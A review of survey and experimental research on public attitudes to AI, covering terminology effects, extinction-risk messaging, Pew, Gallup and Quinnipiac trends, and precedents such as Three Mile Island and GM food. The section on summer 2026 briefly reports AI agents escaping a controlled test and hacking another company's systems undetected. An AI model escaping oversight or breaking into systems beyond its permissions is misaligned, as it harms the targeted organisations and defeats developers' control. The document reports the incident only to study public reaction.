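Zhang and Dafoe asked each of their 2,000 respondents whether they agreed that AI, robots, or "AI and robots" require careful management, choosing one of the three wordings at random. Answers were scored from 2 ("totally agree") to −2 ("totally disagree"). GovAI reports averages of 1.49 for AI, 1.46 for AI and robots, and 1.40 for robots. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Even at the upper end of the margin of error, the true gap between AI and robots would be only about 0.19 points on a scale that spans four points.

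Across the three versions, 82% of respondents agreed and 6% disagreed. If guessers had split evenly between agreeing and disagreeing, no more than 12% of respondents could have been guessing, though others may have agreed with whatever they read. But the statement is a poor test of whether labels affect answers, because few people would deny that robots need careful management. A technology's name could matter much more in a question about banning it.

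Labels do change what people picture. The Center for the Governance of AI describes another experiment in the same survey, in which each respondent saw one of four undefined terms (AI, automation, machine learning or robotics) and ticked which of ten technologies used it. The term affected the answers for every technology except social robots. Many people also read carelessly. Of those who saw "robotics", only 62% ticked social robots and 68% ticked industrial robots, although both answers contained the word "robots". People who skim past a label can't respond to it, so experiments like these probably underestimate the effect on attentive people.

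Zhang and Dafoe also varied the time frame of a question about AI and jobs, which made as little difference as varying the names. The question referred to 10, 20 or 50 years, or gave no period. About a quarter of respondents to each version said they didn't know, and the researchers found no reliable difference among the answers. People are more likely to have a general expectation with no date attached than to expect AI to do all its damage to jobs within ten years. This is a reason not to take the public's early dates for advanced AI too literally.

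In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) found much larger effects when people had only a label to judge by. They recruited 397 English speakers on Prolific, mostly in Britain, and asked each to rate one of ten terms for computer systems that make or support decisions. The table shows how much of the variation in ratings came from the term. With ten groups of this size, chance alone would account for about 2%.

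| Property | Variation due to the term | How "artificial intelligence" compared |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 44% | Less familiar than "computer program" or "algorithm", more than "robot" |
| Tangibility | 36% | Less tangible than "computer" or "robot", more than "algorithm" |
| Competence | 18% | More competent than "algorithm" or "machine learning" |
| Controllability | 14% | Less controllable than "computer", "computer program" or "robot" |
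| Human-likeness | 14% | More human-like than most other terms |
| Complexity | 11% | More complex than "computer" or "automated system" |

Participants thought AI was harder to control than a robot, perhaps because a robot has a body that someone can find and switch off. But the term used for the system made no detectable difference to whether they thought it would do thirteen tasks, such as diagnosing an illness or forecasting the weather, better or worse than a human. Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison with a human led participants to treat every term as meaning "not a human". If they are right, the choice between "AGI" and "superintelligence" may matter less in polls that define both by comparison with people.

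In a second experiment, 622 other participants read about Chris, an employee whose work was either assigned or evaluated by "AI", by a system with one of five other names, or by a human manager. Participants trusted the system more when it was called an "algorithm", a "robot" or a "sophisticated statistical model" than when it was called "AI". They also thought the algorithm and the statistical model were fairer than "AI". But the statistical model got the best ratings of any system for evaluating Chris and the worst for assigning his work.

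Langer and colleagues argue that terminology can determine whether a finding replicates. Lee had found that people trusted an algorithm about as much as a manager to assign work. Langer and colleagues found the same for "robot" and "computer program", but significantly less trust than in a manager for the other four terms they tested. This supports their argument less than it appears to, because one of those four was "algorithm", the word Lee had used, so something besides the term must have differed between the studies. With roughly 45 people in each group, chance could also explain why the difference from a manager was significant for some terms and not others.

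Langer and colleagues found that the label affected fairness and trust, which they measured with one question each, but not a seven-question scale of whether the decision procedure was just. They think that label effects may cancel out over several questions. Most polls on advanced AI use single questions, so the choice of label may affect their results more.

Neither team tested "AGI" or "superintelligence". The effects of wording could well be larger for these terms than for "AI" and "robots", because respondents have never used such systems, and people who know little else about a system have to rely on its name.

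### Describing AI as if it were human

If people find AI creepy when it seems human, as Herd expected, human-like descriptions might alarm them. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, using Americans recruited through Prolific between January and May 2026. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. Some read that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and others that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Two more groups read texts that differed in a similar way but were about recommendation systems, the programs that suggest films or purchases.

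Hou and colleagues used *Bayes factors* to test whether the wording mattered. A Bayes factor of 5 in favor of no effect means the results are five times as likely if the wording makes no difference as they are if it does. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence. The results favored no effect for twelve of the thirteen outcomes, including fear of losing control of AI, and were inconclusive for the other.

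Most participants had presumably met chatbots long before they read the articles, so a few verbs normally used for people may add little to that experience. Hou and colleagues note that repeated exposure over months could still have an effect. Herd was writing about machines that behave like people, so an experiment on how articles describe machines does not refute him.

### Alarming articles and headlines

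Content affected attitudes more than style did. Hou and colleagues gave a fifth group, 97 people in the final sample, unedited excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms from AI. After reading them, participants thought worse of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favor of a real change) and had less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor of 37).

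The change in views of society is the more convincing result, because participants answered the same question both times. The questions about safety testing differed before and after, and everybody got them in the same order, so the wording of the later ones may itself have drawn more skeptical answers. Hou and colleagues also compared these readers' later answers only with their earlier ones, not with the answers of the groups that had read neutral articles, so part of any change could come from spending half an hour thinking about AI.

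More surprisingly, the articles produced little or no change in views on whether AI will replace human workers, and the evidence on fear of losing control was inconclusive. Readers thought worse of AI in general without clearly adopting the fear of losing control, which many warnings about advanced AI emphasize. This looks more like the affect heuristic, a change in overall feeling, than acceptance of an argument. With only 97 readers, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate increase in that fear.

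A much larger set of experiments tested whether warnings about extinction distract people from the harms AI already does, as some critics of those warnings believe. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, who came from the United States and Britain according to DIZH, a research initiative of universities in Zurich. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, drew attention to its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits.

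*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like AI, reports that headlines about existential risk increased participants' concern about catastrophe without reducing their concern about current harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms, such as biased systems, than about existential ones.

The finding that reading about long-term risks did not distract people from current harms is fairly solid because the sample was large. If the three experiments were of equal size and had three or four groups each, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than a tenth of a standard deviation between two groups, so a big drop in concern about current harms would have been obvious. The University of Zurich quotes Hoes's suitably modest conclusion that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of alertness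 to present problems. As the review points out, individual readers may stay alert to both while governments and funders still neglect one.

Concern about AI's current harms and concern about extinction can change separately, which is useful to know when predicting attitudes toward advanced AI. A person may become more worried about extinction while remaining just as worried about biased hiring software. If news about advanced AI affected a whole country as the headlines affected these participants, a poll that covered only current harms would miss the change.

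### Which risks move people to act

People who are concerned about AI are not always ready to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them. Existential risk ranked last in every demographic group. They wrote the paper to advise people who want the public to demand AI regulation, so they had a motive to find out which messages work, but also to draw a clear lesson from untidy evidence.

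They also support the lesson with polling and search data. In polls, around 60% of people say they worry about losing control of AI, yet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite prominent warnings from experts. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, then rose when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. One rise after one set of stories is weak evidence that the stories caused it, and people who search for regulation may do nothing more.

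The findings of Trippenbach and colleagues are compatible with those of Hoes and Gilardi. A headline can make someone more worried about extinction without giving her any idea what to do about it, whereas a parent who hears of a danger to children can take a phone away the same evening or complain to the school. However, a message test measures only the potential for action.

The reasons Trippenbach and colleagues give for the weakness of extinction messages are worth separating, because they lead to different forecasts:

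- *People avoid thoughts of death.* They defend themselves against reminders of it by dismissing the message or holding more tightly to what they already believe. A more visible danger might then produce more denial.
- *People underestimate exponential growth.* Predictions of very rapid progress therefore sound unrealistic. Once the progress had happened, nobody would need to imagine it.
- *People engage poorly with dangers that have no connection to their own experience.* A real machine that did something frightening would supply the experience.

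If the second or third explanation is right, the failure of extinction messages today is little evidence of how people would react to advanced AI, which is roughly Herd's position. If the first is right, indifference could last. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves mention a case that supports the experience explanation over the avoidance one. The 1983 film *The Day After* affected public opinion about nuclear war, although its subject was mass death. They think it succeeded because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many had lived through the bombing of other cities.

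### An hour at Harvard

People who doubt that others will listen to arguments about extinction can cite an event at Harvard University on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies went on developing it largely unimpeded.

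Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report on the 89 people whose two answers they could match. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which sounds dramatic, but 61% of people did not change their answer at all. The average estimate rose by 6 points, from about 51% to 57%. People who said they had known little about the subject moved most:

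| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This was not an experiment, because nobody was assigned to attend and there was no comparison group. The audience was also largely convinced before the talk, when 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who had just heard Soares argue his case may have felt pressure to report higher estimates, even anonymously. Soares was also both the speaker and an author of the study.

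Dropouts make the effect harder to judge. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second. If none of them had changed their minds, the share of respondents who raised their estimates would fall from 33% to 22%. If unpersuaded people were more likely to drop out, the results would overstate the effect.

The pattern by familiarity also has a weakness, because Kestin and Soares asked about prior familiarity only after the event. Someone shaken by the talk may have decided that she had known less than she thought, which would place her in the top row of the table and exaggerate the contrast. Still, it makes sense that newcomers would change their views more easily, since a new argument is a larger share of everything they have heard. Most of the public is presumably closer to the 15 newcomers than to the 42 people who had heard a great deal or considered themselves experts, but these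 newcomers had chosen to spend an evening on the subject.

### From a description to an encounter

All three studies measured opinions soon after people had read or heard something. Langer's participants typically finished in four to eight minutes, Hou's took less than 40 minutes on average, and Kestin and Soares conducted both surveys as part of the event. None of the studies included a follow-up survey weeks later, so their results don't show whether any change in opinion was lasting or the temporary kind that Zaller's theory allows for.

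Experimental effects, such as a 6-point rise after a talk, set neither a minimum nor a maximum for how the public would react to a real superintelligence. The reaction could be larger because a real superintelligence would be far more vivid than an article about one. But experiments also exaggerate influence, because participants are paid to read to the end and nobody interrupts with the opposite view. Hou and colleagues also excluded anyone who failed a test on the text. If a company released a superintelligence, the public would hear from the company, its rivals and politicians all at once, and people might use the machine before they had read anything about it.

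*Deliberative polls* avoid some of these problems. Organizers recruit a random sample of the public and give them balanced briefing material. Participants question experts who disagree, discuss the issue in small groups, and answer the same survey questions before and after the process. Dreksler and colleagues' review includes such methods as an alternative to ordinary surveys. The Harvard event shared a few of these features, with counterarguments and audience questions, but it lacked a random sample and a speaker for the other side.

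A deliberative poll estimates the opinion people would hold if they had thought carefully about advanced AI. This is useful to a government that wants to know what rules the public would accept on reflection. It is less useful for predicting a backlash, because most voters will not spend a weekend studying briefing materials before they react. A sudden scare could lead the rest of the country to adopt a view that the participants had considered and rejected.

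To study how experience with existing AI affects attitudes, researchers could give some randomly chosen people an AI agent that works unattended for hours, give others an ordinary chatbot, and question both groups about superintelligence several months later. This would directly test Herd's prediction about agents. It would also show whether people who find an agent useful become less afraid of more capable machines, or more afraid because they have seen one act on its own.

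## How opinion moved as AI advanced

Since 2021, companies have released far more capable AI while pollsters have kept asking some of the same questions. If new capabilities change people's minds, the answers should have shifted as the systems improved. This is a natural test rather than an experiment, because the whole country lived through the same events and there is no comparison group that went without AI.

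### A jump in 2023, then a plateau

Pew Research Center has asked Americans six times whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned than excited.

| Group | Nov 2021 | Dec 2022 | Jul–Aug 2023 | Aug 2024 | June 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
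| 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

Almost all of the national rise came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only about two weeks before the December interviews, so few respondents could have used it much by then. A change of method can't explain the jump, because Pew Research Center (2026) used the same wording in both surveys and ran both entirely online. Over that period, the share who felt equally concerned and excited fell by 10 points, and the share who were more excited than concerned fell by 5.

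The timing suggests that ChatGPT shifted opinion, but people may have been reacting as much to what others said about AI as to the chatbot itself. In March 2023, prominent academics and executives signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on advanced AI. Anthis and colleagues list the letter among the events that brought the danger of AI to public attention. Nobody can separate the effect of using ChatGPT from the effect of reading such warnings, because both reached the public in the same few months.

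After that, the national figure stayed between 50% and 52%. Sampling error could hide a real change of two or three points, but not another jump as large as the one in 2023. Over the same three years, AI went from chatbots that answered questions to agents that could break into another company's computers.

The two halves of the series therefore support different sides of the argument about present attitudes. Opinion changed sharply and lastingly in 2023, as a skeptic like Herd would expect after a striking new machine appeared. But it barely moved afterward, which suggests that opinion can be stable even when the technology isn't. Perhaps ChatGPT had such an effect because it introduced people to a new kind of machine, while later releases improved a familiar one. If so, the reaction to AGI could depend on whether people see it as something new or as another chatbot update.

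Although the total stayed flat, there were also large changes in opposite directions within age groups. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. With 500 people in each group, chance would rarely produce a change of more than about 6 points.

Many young adults must have changed their minds over those three years, because movement between age groups explains little of the change. About a quarter of the adults under 30 in 2026 were too young for the 2023 survey. If the other three-quarters had still been at 42%, 94% of the newcomers would have had to be more concerned than excited to bring the group to 55%.

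### What moved after 2025

Several other questions show opinion getting worse between 2025 and 2026, a period in which Pew's main question hardly changed.

| What the percentage counts | Pollster | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect more harm than good from AI in their daily lives | Quinnipiac University Poll | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) |
| Expect more harm than good in education | Quinnipiac University Poll | 54% (April 2025) | 64% (March 2026) |
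| Expect fewer job opportunities | Quinnipiac University Poll | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |
| Workers concerned that AI may make their own job obsolete | Quinnipiac University Poll | 21% (April 2025) | 30% (March 2026) |
| Expect fewer US jobs over 20 years | Pew Research Center | 64% (August 2024) | 71% (June 2026) |
| Say AI does more harm than good | Gallup | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
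| Trust information from AI most or almost all of the time | Quinnipiac University Poll | 22% (April 2025) | 21% (March 2026) |
| Say AI affects their daily lives "a lot" | Quinnipiac University Poll | 21% (April 2025) | 21% (March 2026) |

The rise from 44% to 55% in the share of people expecting more harm is too large to be due to chance, but it probably overstates how many people turned against AI, because the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. Among people who gave an opinion, the share expecting more harm rose from 54% to 62%, which is 8 points instead of 11.

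The Quinnipiac University Poll also changed the order of its questions. In 2025, before asking about harm, it asked people about the tools they used and what they used them for. In 2026, it instead asked beforehand how excited and how concerned they were about AI, and whether AI was advancing faster than they had expected. On Zaller and Feldman's theory, respondents in 2026 would have had more worries and fewer uses of AI in mind when they reached the question about harm than respondents in 2025.

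In Gallup's surveys, the share of people who saw AI as doing more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% by 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Comparing only the first and last figures would hide the drop in between.

*Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) helps date the turn with a survey that has recruited 11 new Americans through Prolific every day since April 2024. It asks how far they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence." On a scale from −3 to 3, average support fell from 0.99 in the first 30 days to 0.46 in the 30 days ending May 31, 2026. Jones reports a margin of error of about 0.05 for each average, which looks too small for some 330 people. Based on the spread of answers implied by his comparison of men and women, the margin appears to be about 0.18, but even then the fall is too large to be chance.

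In a statistical model that Jones calls speculative, support rose by about 0.41 points a year until April 18, 2025, give or take a few weeks, and then fell by about 0.98 points a year. Prolific's users sign up for paid online tasks, so they may have unusual reasons to worry about automation. But Gallup's data also show attitudes improving until 2025 and then worsening.

A third source, *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025), shows a hint of the earlier improvement. In surveys of a national probability panel in February 2024 and February 2025, overall views of AI scientists did not change significantly, but agreement that AI science benefits "me" rose from 3.15 to 3.34 on a five-point scale.

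People's reasons for opposing AI seem to have become more practical. Jones invited respondents to explain their answers, and the odds that an explanation mentioned water or electricity rose about 6.5-fold each year. Together with the growing worry about jobs, this suggests that much of the recent decline in opinion comes from the harms people see in current AI, and may have little to do with how intelligent the systems have become.

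Young adults' opinions have changed most on nearly every measure. In Gallup's surveys, the share of adults under 30 who saw more harm than good in AI was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. The share expecting job losses rose from 62% to 75% in the last year. Jones found that support for AI development fell faster among younger respondents, and Pew's series shows the same pattern for excitement. Although the national total barely changed, young people's relatively relaxed answers in 2023 would have been a very poor guide to their attitudes in 2026.

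### Repeated questions about advanced AI

The best evidence on how views of advanced AI changed covers the period around ChatGPT's release. The AIMS survey asked the same questions in late 2021 and in April and May 2023. Anthis and colleagues report that the share who thought robots and AI might harm them personally rose from 50.7% to 58.7%, and the share who thought they might harm future generations rose from 69.2% to 74.7%. These increases are smaller than the jump in Pew's series, although the questions are too different for a close comparison.

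Support for banning sentient AI, meaning AI that can have good or bad experiences such as happiness and suffering, rose from 57.7% to 61.5% over a year and a half. The increase narrowly missed statistical significance after adjusting for the large number of questions in the survey. A separate AIMS survey a few months later, between May and July 2023, found 69.5% support for the same ban, but it had a different set of questions, with more about the risks to humans. The 8-point difference between the surveys is about twice the earlier increase, so small movements in support for such bans are weak evidence that people changed their minds. The survey included a question about banning smarter-than-human AI only in 2023, so it provides no trend on that question.

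Jones and Steven Skiena asked Americans directly about AGI in 2021 and 2023. *Attitudes toward artificial general intelligence* reports that they became more convinced that AGI could be built but less convinced that it should be. They also disagreed more strongly that it should have the same rights as a human being. If people objected to AGI mainly because it was strange, one would expect it to become more welcome as it came to seem more realistic, but it became less so.

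Views of current and advanced AI therefore worsened together between 2021 and 2023. This fits the idea that one influences the other, but ChatGPT and the public warnings could have affected each separately.

Opinion about the pace of AI development seems to have changed little since mid-2023. At that time, 48.9% of AIMS respondents said development was too fast, compared with 64% in the AP-NORC poll in September 2026. But 18.6% of AIMS respondents chose "not sure", while almost all AP-NORC respondents picked a speed. If the unsure respondents are excluded, the AIMS figure is 60%, and the difference between the polls falls from 15 points to 4.

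### The summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI AI agents escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, and neither company knew at first. In September, a researcher at Anthropic, another leading AI developer, publicly quit over concern that AI could wipe out humanity. Major AI companies also called for slower development. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes these events alongside a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on September 20.

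Pew's latest survey ended on June 28, so its flat series can't show how people reacted to later events. Reuters/Ipsos polls had been asking since March about AI's effect on society. In September, 39% said the effect was negative, up from 36% in August and the highest figure so far, according to The Straits Times. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, so the 3-point rise could easily be due to chance. The August poll also came after the break-in, so the comparison is a better test of reactions to September's warnings than of reactions to the break-in.

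Polls about the pace of AI span the whole summer. In the AP-NORC poll reported by the Los Angeles Times, taken after the break-in and the warnings, the share who said "too fast" was within a point of what Pew and YouGov had found before those events. Differences between the three pollsters could hide a change of a few points, but a large national shift would be hard to miss.

Fears for humanity had not changed dramatically either. In August 2025, 58% of adults told Reuters and Ipsos that AI could risk the future of humankind and 20% disagreed, according to Government Technology. In October 2026, 62% of registered voters told the same pollsters that AI "could get out of control". The October question is arguably closer to another one from the 2025 poll. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reports that 67% expected AI to have unpredictable consequences that people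 would ultimately be unable to control.

The break-in may still have influenced fear of hacking specifically, since hacking topped the list of risks in ABC News' October poll. But without results for the same question from an earlier poll, there is no way to measure any change.

### Why the reaction was small

One possible reason is that concern was already too high to rise much. This is plausible for some questions, such as whether the government should keep AI under human control, which about eight in ten adults call extremely or very important. But it explains others poorly. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, only 39% of respondents called AI's effect on society negative and 11% called it positive, so half had no clear view. Pew's 52% could also have risen.

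Pew's question measures whether concern or excitement is stronger, so it cannot detect growing alarm among people who were already more concerned than excited. Someone who felt slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and was terrified by 2026 would have given the same answer both times.

Inattention probably explains more of the plateau before the summer than of the response to the summer. Gallup found that the share of Americans who thought AI performed worse than people fell between 2023 and 2026 by 7 percentage points for driving a car, 6 for financial advice and 5 for medical advice. The share who thought it performed better hardly changed, so much of the public may not have noticed how quickly AI was improving. But the Quinnipiac University Poll found in March that 51% of respondents thought AI was developing faster than they had expected.

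By September, the warnings were harder to miss. The Straits Times reported that 69% of respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed the news that major AI companies wanted a slowdown. People exaggerate how closely they follow the news, but even a much smaller audience could have moved a national poll if most of its members had changed their minds.

Perhaps people had already made up their minds. Someone who learned about AI from *The Terminator* would hardly be surprised that an AI had escaped from a test, and the news might make the danger feel closer without changing their survey answers. This could explain why the figures on the pace of AI and its threat to humankind held steady. It fits young adults less well, since their concern kept rising long after 2023.

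The break-in, in which an AI agent hacked a company, should count as at least a partial test of Herd's prediction that such agents would set off sudden alarm. The available polls show no sudden change in the direction of opinion. They are much less informative about urgency, which Herd expected to change most among people who already feared AI. Skeptics could reply that nothing resembling AGI has yet appeared in public view, since most people learned of the break-in from news reports about two companies' computers and did not see a machine pursue its own goals. This may well be right, but it is too easy an answer if it can explain away every muted reaction.

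In Pew's surveys, concern about AI rose among Democrats and fell among Republicans between 2023 and 2025, so the national total stayed almost unchanged.

### How the parties changed places

Republicans had been more likely than Democrats since 2021 to feel more concerned than excited about AI. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that this gap, about 13 points in 2023, had closed by June 2025. The share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in June 2025. Among Republicans, it fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025, to 50%.

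By September 2026, Democrats appeared much more worried than Republicans. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. This 22-point gap isn't directly comparable to the 1-point gap Pew found fifteen months earlier, because Pew asked how people felt about AI in daily life, while AP-NORC asked about the speed of development, which had become a political dispute. President Trump opposed a slowdown, so a Republican who thought AI was moving too fast would have been disagreeing with him.

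A comparison using the same question shows a much smaller change. In April 2025, 50% of Democrats and 46% of Republicans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. In March 2026, the figures were 59% and 52%. Both parties had become more negative, and the gap between them had grown from 4 points to 7, which is well within what chance could produce with a few hundred people in each party.

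The partisan gap also depends heavily on the level of concern being counted. In the same March poll, 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans were at least somewhat concerned about AI, a gap of 11 points. The gap grew to 21 points among those who were "very concerned" (49% and 28%). In October, ABC News found that 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans thought AI was bad for society. But CBS News concluded from a mid-September poll of adults that views of AI didn't closely follow age or partisanship.

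To explain the reversal, Jones suggests that people may be more willing to support a powerful new technology when their own party is in power. In his daily survey, Republicans' support for developing AI overtook Democrats' in December 2024, a month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress. Pew's surveys fit this explanation, since Republicans were more worried than Democrats under President Biden and the difference disappeared under Trump. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports a similar reversal in confidence that the government can regulate AI effectively.

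If Jones is right, the party gap partly reflects trust in whoever is in charge, and a Democratic president could narrow or reverse it without any change in the technology. He also warns that AI could become as partisan as climate science. It was far less partisan in early 2025, when Walter and colleagues found that political ideology explained 2% of the variation in views of AI scientists. In 2023, ideology explained 31% of the variation in views of climate scientists.

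## What happened with earlier technologies and threats

Pollsters have too few years of data on AI to show how people feel about a feared machine after living with it for decades. But they asked about nuclear power, genetically modified food, in vitro fertilization and nanotechnology early enough that the first answers can be checked against later events. Herd used COVID-19, which is not a technology, as his precedent for sudden alarm about AGI.

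### Nuclear power and Three Mile Island

In the 1970s, far more Americans favored nuclear power than opposed it. Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, a review of more than forty polls, reports that supporters led by three to one in an early Harris poll and by two to one in October 1978. On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident did no apparent harm to anyone's health, but 41% of people in a national poll said they were "deeply disturbed" by it.

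Harris had been asking whether people favored building more nuclear power plants, and went on asking:

| When Harris asked | Supporters' lead over opponents |
|---|---|
| Before the accident | 26 points |
| Shortly after it | 1 point |
| August 1979 | 19 points |
| October–November 1979 | Opponents ahead in two polls |
| January 1980 | 12 points |

The second drop came around when the Kemeny Commission, the official inquiry, published its report. Support fell when the accident was in the news and rose when it wasn't, much as Zaller and Feldman's theory would predict. But nine months after the accident, the lead was still only about half what it had been.

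Some opinions hardly changed. In the week after the accident, 67% of people told Harris that nuclear plants were very or somewhat safe, compared with 64% the previous October. Opposition to a plant in one's own community didn't rise either, because it had already risen by October 1978, when people opposed a local plant by 56% to 35%, a sharp reversal from earlier years. Resources for the Future suggests that this earlier change softened the accident's effect.

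Answers also depended on how much reassurance the question contained. Between 67% and 75% approved of a temporary halt to new nuclear plants until safety questions had been answered, but only 15% to 20% wanted to shut every plant permanently and build no more. At most 26% objected to new licenses if the government insisted on better safety standards. Many of the people who wanted to wait until nuclear power was safe were evidently willing to see more plants built. Many Americans who now say the same about superintelligence may also be willing to see it built.

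A majority still supported nuclear power ten years after the accident. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says* reports that support was 45% in 1999, down 10 points from 1989, which implies 55% support in 1989. Trust in the nuclear industry fared worse, reaching an all-time low after the accident, according to *Nuclear reactions*, an article in a policy journal.

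Researchers disagree about whether the accident stopped the industry's growth. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue that it turned the public against nuclear energy and halted the growth of the American reactor fleet. Hultman and Koomey (2013) point out that 40% of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident, when the industry already faced serious economic and competitive problems. Utilities had almost stopped ordering new reactors by then.

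The Harris figures don't fit the claim that the accident turned the public against nuclear energy, at least in the first year. The effect on the industry is harder to judge. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* says that the accident brought more regulation and stricter enforcement, and stricter rules can make a reactor more expensive. A utility that canceled an order in 1982 might have done so for economic reasons that had partly political causes. But looking only at the accident and the industry's later decline would overstate the role of public fear.

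### Genetically modified food in Europe

Opinion on genetically modified (GM) food changed more slowly and over a longer period. The European Union's Eurobarometer surveys asked people whether they agreed that GM food should be encouraged. *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* (European Commission, 2010) gives the results by country, leaving out people with no opinion. In 1996, majorities agreed in eight of the fifteen member countries. By 1999, support had fallen in thirteen of them, by as much as 28 points in Greece, and only Finland, the Netherlands and Spain still had majorities in favor.

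No accident with GM food turned Europeans against it. Shipments of modified American soybeans began to reach Europe in late 1996, bringing into shops a product that most people had known only as an idea. The European Commission report describes a wider crisis of confidence in technology and regulation during the 1990s, which it attributes to BSE ("mad cow disease"), contaminated blood and other apparent failures by regulators. Europeans seem to have judged GM food partly by how officials had handled unrelated dangers. Something similar could happen with advanced AI if a scandal over another technology convinced people that regulators couldn't protect them.

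From late 1998 until 2004, the Union authorized no new GM crops. Its members never formally adopted a ban, so critics called the halt a *de facto* moratorium. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained about it to the World Trade Organization, according to Patenting Lives (2006), a blog. Approvals stopped about two years after the 1996 survey, while opinion was still falling. Because the next survey came only in 1999, the Eurobarometer can't show whether governments were following public opinion or the reverse. In 2010, support was generally lower in countries that banned GM crops than in countries that grew them, but this too could mean that opinion influenced policy, that policy influenced opinion, or both.

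Support recovered in some countries, though not for good. In Britain, it went from 52% in 1996 to 37%, 46%, 35% and finally 44% in 2010. Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2003), in *Climate change for biotechnology*, wrote after the first rebound that the British public was still open to persuasion, and the next survey found support back down by 11 points. By 2010, none of the fifteen countries had a majority in favor. Across the whole Union, now with 27 members, 23% of people supported GM food and 61% opposed it. (The report's text gives 27% and 57%, which its own chart shows as the results for 2005.)

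Meanwhile, optimism about biotechnology in general had recovered. CORDIS's *Europeans becoming more optimistic about biotechnology, survey finds* reports that it fell to a low of 41% in 1999 but was close to its 1991 level by 2005. Pincock's *More Europeans back biotech* adds that medical and industrial uses gained support after 2002, while opposition to agricultural uses remained widespread. A forecaster who used the general trend to predict attitudes toward GM food would have wrongly expected them to recover too. This counts against assuming that attitudes toward advanced AI will rise and fall with attitudes toward AI in general, even if the two are correlated among individuals.

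### In vitro fertilization

In vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors fertilize an egg outside the body and place the embryo in the uterus, is the usual example of a technology that people dreaded and then accepted. Louise Brown, the first baby conceived this way, was born in England on July 25, 1978. The columnist Ronald Bailey writes that revulsion "swiftly gave way to approval" after her birth. His evidence for the revulsion includes a 1969 Harris poll in which a majority of Americans believed that producing test-tube babies was "against God's will".

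The Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), a collection of papers for a US government department, reprints two polls from the second week after the birth. Gallup found that 93% of Americans had heard of the baby, 60% favored the procedure and 27% opposed it. 53% said they would use it themselves if they couldn't otherwise have a child. Harris interviewed 1,501 women and found 52% in favor, 24% against and 24% unsure.

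It is less certain that many people changed their minds. Asking whether something is against God's will is different from asking whether doctors should do it. Gallup also asked people to choose between opposing IVF because it was "not natural" and favoring it because it would let a married couple have a child, so everyone heard about the benefit before answering. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy Birthday Louise* argues that people first reacted to the birth with wonder and hope, and that some are now rewriting the history because the public opposes cloning and "designer babies". The center is an advocacy group with a position on those technologies, but the 1978 polls support its account of the first reaction. Nobody can say how large the change was without a poll that asked the same question before and after the birth.

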